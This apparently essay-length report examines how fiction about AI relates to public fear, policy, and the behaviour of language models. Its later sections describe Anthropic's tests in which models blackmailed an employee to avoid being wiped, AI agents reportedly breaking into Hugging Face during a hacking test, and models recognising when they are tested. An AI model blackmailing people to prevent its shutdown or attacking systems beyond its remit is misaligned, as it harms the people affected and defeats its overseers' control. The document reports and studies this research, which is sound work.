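Interpreting a story can explain why its plot made sense to its audience, but it can't measure how many people were afraid or how afraid they were. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024), which compares France, India, Japan and the United States, says that researchers know relatively little about whether such stories influence what different publics think.

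Critics also tend to discuss famous works, which can make a plot look more common than it is. Suppose writers produce 1,000 stories about AI, and 100 of them are about an uprising. If 10% of the uprising stories become famous but only 2% of the others do, the famous stories will include 10 about uprisings and 18 about other things. If critics discuss only the famous stories, about 36% of the stories they discuss will be about uprisings, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

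Larger samples of stories help with this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that used computational methods to sort fictional AIs into four types. One type is very humanlike and usually works as a metaphor for people, while another looks little like a person and is closer to infrastructure. But someone still has to choose the stories, and the number of stories doesn't show how many people are afraid.

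Even a hit play is ambiguous evidence of what its audience feared. *R.U.R.* ran for 184 performances in New York from October 1922, and people may have bought tickets because they feared a workers' revolt, because they hoped for one, or for an unrelated reason such as the costumes. Nobody surveyed them about their reasons, and George Gallup didn't found his polling institute until 1935.

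## Do the stories change what the public and governments fear?

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they worried about AI threatening humanity, but the polls don't show that films or novels caused the worry. Researchers who have tested whether science fiction affects the general public have found little effect. Fiction seems to influence what people can imagine more than what they expect to happen. It has occasionally reached governments more directly, most famously in 1983, when Ronald Reagan asked his top general about the plot of a film he had just watched.

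### What Americans feared in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans polled were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% had little or no concern. The poll covered 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

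A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still answer that they are somewhat concerned about it, so Politico asked about the size of the risk. Its pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two thirds "warn of moderate risk", which is easy to misread because 37% chose one of the two higher levels.

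Far fewer people say that extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. In the survey, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. About 5% of everyone else also put AI in their top two, so expecting extinction made hardly any difference to how people ranked the issue. Some who expected extinction may have thought that nothing could be done, and others may not have meant their answer very seriously.

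If takeover films were the main source of the worry, people would presumably worry most about machines acting by themselves. They don't. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. YouGov found the same order when it interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. This counts only slightly against the influence of films, because the stories also contain plenty of people misusing machines, such as the governments that arm the robots in *R.U.R.*

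Recent news is a more obvious cause. Days before these polls, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to that week's warnings.

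But some answers changed little after the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a rise that could be chance in a sample of that size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to its result in March, before the Hugging Face attack. Many people were already uneasy before the summer. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April to pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

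Differences between political groups are harder to explain by fiction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. *The Terminator* has been available to both groups since 1984, so it can't easily explain why concern rose only among liberals. Party politics probably explains more of the gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a later poll in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

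People can also want AI to slow down without expecting a takeover. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said AI was moving too quickly in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. They might be thinking of their jobs. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

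### Do the films make people more afraid?

In a 2018 article, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether fiction influences attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and people who want to develop them reply that the name exploits Hollywood films to frighten the public.

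The two researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions, and asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the question about films and series before giving an opinion on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

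Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans' dislike of these weapons probably has more to do with the weapons than with the films.

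The finding about devoted viewers is a correlation, because people chose how much science fiction to watch. Suppose that films have no effect on anyone's opinion, and that 200 people in a sample of 1,000 follow military technology closely. Of these 200, 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 70% oppose autonomous weapons. Of the other 800, 15% watch a lot of it and 50% oppose the weapons. There are then 240 heavy viewers, of whom 144, or 60%, oppose the weapons, compared with 52% of everyone else. The eight-point gap arises because heavy viewers are more likely to follow military technology. Distrust of machines could also lead people to watch more science fiction, if those who already distrust machines enjoy films in which machines are the villains.

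The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the researchers, not the viewers, decided who received it. It shows that thinking about films can change how fans answer a question a few minutes later, but not that watching the films made them oppose the weapons.

The study could also have missed a small overall effect. If 50% of one group of 500 opposed the weapons, and the reminder raised this to 54% in a second group of 500, a study of this size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference. An effect limited to fans would also barely change the national figure. If fans were a tenth of the population and films made them ten percentage points more opposed, national opposition would rise by one point.

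Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, ran a stricter test by assigning 56 students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who investigate a man building a time machine. Afterwards, and again about two weeks later, the students answered questions about robots that help old people, using a five-point scale.

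The students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. The difference was a full point on the scale, and it had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use a robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers estimated that this route added 0.30 points to willingness. The total difference was only 0.16, including 0.03 directly from the film, so other routes must have subtracted about 0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may also put some people off. The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the gain in clarity,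 because the researchers controlled only which film people saw and the later steps are correlations.

The effect of a friendly robot is also weak evidence for the effect of a hostile one. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have made people less accepting. The obvious way to test stories in which machines win would be to show some people *The Terminator* and others a thriller without robots, then ask both groups about AI some weeks later.

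Research on a different kind of disaster film suggests why even a strong effect on viewers might not show up in polls. The psychologist Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change causes a sudden ice age, worried more about the climate than those who hadn't, even after he controlled for differences such as politics. But only about one adult in ten had seen the film, and national opinion barely moved.

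### Why bad futures are easier to imagine

People can know the plot of a takeover story without having seen or read it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or internet jokes. This makes the influence of fiction very hard to measure, because a survey can't compare people who know the story with people who have never heard of it.

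Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures, describing wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used the name of a film as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway.

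The good futures were mostly vague or modest. Students hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots to do the washing-up. Convenience was by far the most common theme. Few students could think of a film that showed a good future. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. They think it could matter politically, because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to work towards one.

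Few of the students took the films as predictions. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated a real problem. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

These answers suggest that fiction gives people words for their fears without necessarily making them more afraid. But the two effects may be hard to separate. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. If imagining an election result can do this, decades of detailed depictions of machine wars might also affect what people expect, even those who call the films unrealistic.

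A familiar plot can also make people take a real danger less seriously. Vicsek and Pinter warn that some may dismiss a concern about AI because it sounds like a film. A student who thinks rogue AI is a problem for the 22nd century has little reason to ask what companies are testing now.

Students in the second group relied less on films, because many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using these tools showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought that if a chatbot could already talk so fluently, the films might be partly right. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people each time, so they can't tell how any one person's views changed. Their sample is also small and doesn't represent Hungarian students or Hungarians in general.

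### Reagan and *WarGames*

A film that has little effect on the average viewer can still matter if the president sees it. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

In his book *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that a few days later Reagan described the plot at length at a White House meeting with members of Congress about nuclear missiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

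In September 1984, fifteen months after the film opened, Reagan signed a directive called NSDD-145. It declared that government computers were vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access, and gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting them. Some members of Congress disliked giving a spy agency so much influence over civilian computers. In 1987 Congress passed a law that made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for security standards on most unclassified government systems.

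A House committee watched part of the film at a 1983 hearing on computer security. The next year, a committee report on the country's first federal computer crime law cited the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do.

*WarGames* probably did more to speed up the directive than to cause it. Experts already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him while working on the script. Officials would have heard about the problem anyway, because teenagers from Milwaukee made national news in the summer of 1983 by breaking into computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital. But Ware's warning was sixteen years old by the time Reagan asked his question, and officials answer a president's questions quickly.

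Reagan's government responded to only half of the plot of *WarGames*. Its directive, NSDD-145, was about keeping intruders like the teenager out of computers. It did nothing to limit what a computer could decide once it was running, which is the danger in the stories of Skynet and Colossus. In the film, the teenager can do so much damage because the military has replaced the officers who launch its missiles with a computer, after some of them refused to turn their keys in a drill.

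Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine near the start. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, Reed told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't been worried before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about". This is much weaker evidence than the Reagan story, because Biden had been discussing AI with scientists and company leaders for months, and Reed said only that the film added to an existing concern.

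### The campaign against killer robots

Scholars of international relations have often claimed that popular culture influences policy, but have seldom tested this by watching policy being made. Before her survey with Young, Carpenter tried to do so for autonomous weapons in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners and attended major events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group of organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons.

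The campaign used science fiction. In February 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published an article on its website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", referring to a new film about a police officer rebuilt as a machine. Journalists did the same. When governments met at the United Nations that May to discuss the weapons, a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots".

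Interviews and observation are a good way to find out how campaigners use such references, but are less suited to finding out whether the references affect anyone else. Young and Carpenter's survey suggests that the name "killer robots" did not make the public more hostile to the weapons, so the campaign's critics were probably wrong to think the name had frightened people into opposing them. The name may still have helped by getting newspapers to write about a technical subject. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

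### "Skynet Day"

Newspapers turned to *The Terminator* again in July 2026, when part of the press called the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in "Skynet Day".

The comparison helped readers who had never heard of reward hacking or isolated test environments understand at once that an AI system had attacked an outside organisation without its makers' orders or knowledge. These were the most alarming facts of the case, and the comparison conveyed them accurately. A headline about a misconfigured security evaluation would have been more precise, but fewer people would have read the article.

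Everything else that people know about Skynet was misleading. It means to exterminate people, whereas the agents at OpenAI took little interest in them. *Terminator 2* is also a poor guide to what to do next. Its heroes blow up the company's laboratory and destroy the chip from which engineers are developing Skynet, but OpenAI needed better monitoring and stricter limits on what its agents could reach. If the machine is the villain, readers have less reason to ask why OpenAI had left those precautions out.

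The name could also have made the incident easier to dismiss. Someone who places machine uprisings in the distant future, as many of the Budapest students did, might see "Skynet Day" in a headline and assume the newspaper was exaggerating. After learning that nobody died and the agents had no plan to rule anyone, that reader could conclude that nothing important had happened.

No poll measured how many readers reacted in either way. Quinnipiac asked its question about people and autonomous agents two months later, in September, but neither of the possible answers fully describes the attack. No person told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but people had set them a hacking test and switched off many of their safeguards.

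## Do the stories make real AI systems behave worse?

The stories may make real AI systems behave worse, but the best evidence covers all writing about AI and doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including plot summaries of *The Terminator* and research papers on how AI could go wrong. In one experiment, small models made better choices in imaginary dilemmas when researchers removed most text about AI from their training data, and improved far more when researchers added accounts of well-behaved AI.

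### How a description could become behaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. To predict stories well, it has to learn how each kind of character usually behaves. Developers then train it to answer people as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training text betray their makers, the model may treat betrayal as normal for the assistant too. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, after the blog post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). TurnTrout is the online name of Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner.

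Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of a model behaving as its training text described. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. A story about Skynet doesn't mention the model or its maker, so it could affect the model's behaviour only if the model applied to itself what it had learned about AIs in general.

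Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the misbehaviour that researchers find in tests closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

The clearest case in a commercial system involves research rather than fiction. While training its Claude 4 models, the AI company Anthropic found that a model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own studies. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because it had published transcripts from the study, which ended up in the training text. The company had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

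### An experiment with different training texts

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by building models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

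The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The misaligned choice always offers some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from articles and podcasts about AI safety and from a textbook. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own.

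For each dilemma from the articles, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. Some looked like news reports or research papers, others like science fiction or film summaries. The researchers left the textbook dilemmas out of these documents so they could check whether a model had learned anything more general than the answers to particular questions.

The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned choice. The last column gives the results after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions and avoid harm, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

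| Training text | Article dilemmas | Textbook dilemmas | Article dilemmas after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Accounts of aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

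A model that guessed would pick the misaligned choice half the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, was close to guessing and had not learned a strong preference for that choice. The rise to 51% is weak evidence of harm, because there was no similar rise on the textbook dilemmas. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each text, at about $35,000 per model, so they can't say how much two models trained on the same text would have differed.

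After the further training, the model that had seen the extra bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly, but they haven't tested this.

Bad examples can still do harm. When the researchers added them only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model clearly preferred the misaligned choice, even in the textbook dilemmas. It also remained worse than the ordinary model after further training. Adding the examples late required only about a tenth as many invented documents, so timing seems to matter more than amount.

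The good examples had the largest effect, and that effect did carry over to the textbook. But the examples did not make the model hard to corrupt. When the researchers trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four began to give harmful answers on other subjects too.

Answering the dilemmas is also very different from acting in real life. The model only picks a single letter, and models of this size couldn't carry out most of the plans they choose. The results show what a model predicts an AI would do, which may not be what a more capable model would do if it had the chance.

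### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic has tested more capable models in situations where they can act. In one fictional scenario, a model has the goal of serving American interests and can read and send email at the organisation where it works. It learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in tests like this.

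*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of such behaviour in its own models. The researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Claude might have generalised wrongly from other training, such as practice at difficult tasks. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

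They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations in which the model could only talk, whereas the blackmail test let it use tools. Further training by trial and reward made the models behave better, which would be surprising if the first or second explanation were correct.

One test gave some support to the idea that Claude was reverting to behavior learned in pretraining. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name, the model partly stops playing the well-behaved character from its safety training and treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. They write that it "most likely" learned from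 science fiction what to expect of AIs in such stories, but they did not test this.

They first tried training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced it almost to zero.

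The researchers also tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was written to match the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

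### Is fiction to blame?

Neither study answers this question. Tice and colleagues removed any document that named one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL or Skynet, but they also removed documents that mentioned AI companies, safety organisations or any of 151 general AI terms. They also removed documents containing both a word such as "robot" and one such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The improvement from 45% to 31% could have come from removing stories, research, news or some combination. Removing only the fiction from one model's pretraining text and only the research from another's would help to separate their effects.

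The success of good stories also doesn't prove that bad stories caused the bad behavior. A driving course can prevent accidents among new drivers even if they never picked up bad habits from car chases in films. At Anthropic, conversations giving advice to users worked even better than the stories, but nobody thinks the blackmail happened because the model had read too little advice.

A rival explanation is instrumental convergence, under which a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being wiped. When one model chose blackmail, its written reasoning was that it had to act because being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests. But the model could have learned this argument from text about AI, so the reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right.

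The name test is more useful here. Sonnet 4 behaved differently when the AI was called something else, even though the name didn't change its goal or its chance of success. This suggests that the model wasn't only calculating how to reach its goal, and that its idea of the character it was playing also mattered. That idea could have come from research papers, news reports or human villains instead of stories about AI.

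The agents that attacked Hugging Face took little interest in people, so they are also hard to explain as imitations of Skynet. Fiction may still have affected them in ways that nobody has looked for, but rewards in training better explain most of what they did.

### Knowing a villain's choices without copying them

A model that has learned how fictional villains behave can use that knowledge to avoid behaving like them. When Tice and colleagues gave their dilemmas to GPT-5.2, it picked the misaligned choice less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to pick what a misaligned AI would choose.

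In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used fictional machines' decisions to write rules for real robots. They had Google's Gemini model recall important decisions by AIs and robots in 824 works, most of them fiction, and suggest alternatives. Three people then judged 264 possible answers to 51 dilemmas from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*. Where all three agreed, the machines' original decisions matched their judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini's judgement matched theirs 79.4% of the time, while guessing would match about half the time.

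Gemini also wrote rules based on the stories. One, from *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which is what B1-66ER pleads at its trial. When the researchers had Gemini look for problems in the rule, it identified this exception as a loophole and changed the rule to forbid self-defence that could harm a human.

Gemini agreed with the human judges most often, 95.8% of the time, when given an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws rather than the new rules. The new rules helped most when the researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad. Agreement then fell to 23.3% without rules but stayed at 92.3% with the longest set, which has more than 300,000 characters.

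These results show that a model that has learned the plot of *The Terminator* can still identify Skynet's choice as a bad one. However, three judges is a very small sample, and Gemini sometimes got the plots wrong. It said Skynet attacked to preserve life on the planet, when Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. Good judgement also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Anthropic's test, a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but still carried it out.

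### Should authors write different stories?

Some critics of *AI 2027* have told its publisher, the AI Futures Project, to stop writing about treacherous AI because such writing could cause the behaviour it warns about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Its members have also pointed out that if stories about AI behaving badly make real AI worse, stories about AI behaving well should make it better.

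A single author has very little influence on what a model learns. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, so one novel would be less than one part in three million. The invented documents they added during pretraining were equivalent in length to about 38,000 novels. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people retell it in reviews, jokes and headlines such as "Skynet Day", but new authors can't withdraw the famous stories that already exist.

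AI companies can do much more, and cheaply. They can remove accounts of bad AI from the training data, label them as bad during training, or add accounts of good AI. Removing accounts of bad AI is difficult, and in the experiment it made little further difference once the researchers had added accounts of good AI. Adding those near the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens for some of their documents, so at that price the half a billion tokens they added near the end would cost about $250, although a larger model might need more. But the accounts of good AI lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

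An author who still wants to help would do better to write about an AI that faces a real temptation than about one that is just pleasant. Tice and colleagues also tried classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These rewrites helped much less than their documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, many of which describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Kutasov and colleagues found that showing the reasons for a good choice works better than showing the choice alone. Their own stories did help, but they don't know which features a story needs to be effective.

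The case for caution is stronger for researchers than for novelists. Redwood Research found that in some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, said so more than 80% of the time. According to Transformer, this is probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood wants companies to keep discussions of security measures out of the training text. He argues that an AI would then have to work out for itself how to get round the measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.

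## Can a story count as evidence about risk?

A story can influence voters, presidents and perhaps language models, but it is not evidence that its events are likely, because its author chose them. It can still draw attention to a danger or a step that nobody had considered, though estimating the danger's probability requires other methods.

### Films as case histories

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mistake of treating fiction as evidence "generalising from fictional evidence". According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he first used the term in a 2003 talk. He set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences.

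When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People would ask whether a very intelligent machine hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet and set a precedent. He doesn't claim that they believed the films, and notes that nobody who had seen the Terminator series hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the series gives for the war.

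Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a story as evidence. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using a fictional character's misfortunes to argue about the real world. Vinge's choice might be slight evidence of what he expected, but novelists also have other reasons for what they write.

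An observation is evidence of a danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI agents will be hard to control. James Cameron would have made *The Terminator* either way, so your estimate should stay at 10% after you see the film. Now suppose a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had a 60% chance if such agents are hard to control and a 20% chance if they aren't. After the break-in, your estimate should rise to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%.

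Storytellers also can't show how unsure they are, because they have to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can leave several open. In Yudkowsky's parody of a novelist who tries to show uncertainty, the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc from Stonehenge.

Starting from a film also singles out one possibility without the evidence needed to justify considering it. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one from about 10³⁰, and after 98 bits four are left. The figure is illustrative, but it explains why he objects to the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" Nearly all the evidence would be needed to show why capsules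 deserve more attention than countless other possibilities.

### Good stories and dull disasters

In 2002 Nick Bostrom described a related problem he called good-story bias. People encounter most ideas about the future in films, television and novels, so futures that make good plots seem more familiar and realistic. Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. He thought such an extinction might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, though it would be less entertaining to watch.

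Audiences select stories too. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) points out that some films, such as *Interstellar*, show AIs cooperating with people, but that audiences remember the AIs that resemble Frankenstein's creature. The essay adds that these stories are more a promise of an epic future than a warning against it. Few writers want a plot in which the AI turns out to be less capable than expected, so good-story bias may make people overestimate how powerful AI will become as well as how hostile.

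Bostrom thought people should correct for the bias by putting less weight on dramatic disasters and more on dull ones, and that this might even increase their estimate of the total risk. For AI, this correction would mean worrying less about a thirty-year war with robots and more about an attack that is over in hours, or about gradual disempowerment, which has no villain or battles.

### Why details make a story convincing

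The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that B happens, because every case of both is also a case of B. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often judge the combination more probable anyway, and called this error the conjunction fallacy.

One of their experiments used 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The second estimate should have been lower because it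 added a condition, but it was more than three times as high.

Each person in this experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to the suspension that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. But in another experiment, 115 students saw both options together and had to say whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more probable, yet 58% chose it. When the question gave the age of an unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. A plausible connection between the two facts apparently makes the combination more convincing.

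Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and asked students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. The students ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, even though he could have killed him for some other reason. AM's resentment of its makers likewise makes its attack easier to believe, but a machine might also start a war for other reasons.

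A plot might have five steps: people build an AI that could defeat them, it acquires aims they didn't intend, they fail to notice in time, it attacks, and it wins. If each step has a probability of 0.7 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 0.17. Someone who finds every step likely should therefore still expect the whole plot not to happen. Adding a sixth step with the same probability, in which survivors hold out in tunnels, lowers the total to about 0.12, though most readers will probably find the story more convincing with that detail.

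### "That's just science fiction"

If a film isn't evidence for a danger, it isn't evidence against it either. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also wrote about a Martian invasion. Knowing that a novelist described both doesn't help anyone tell which danger was real.

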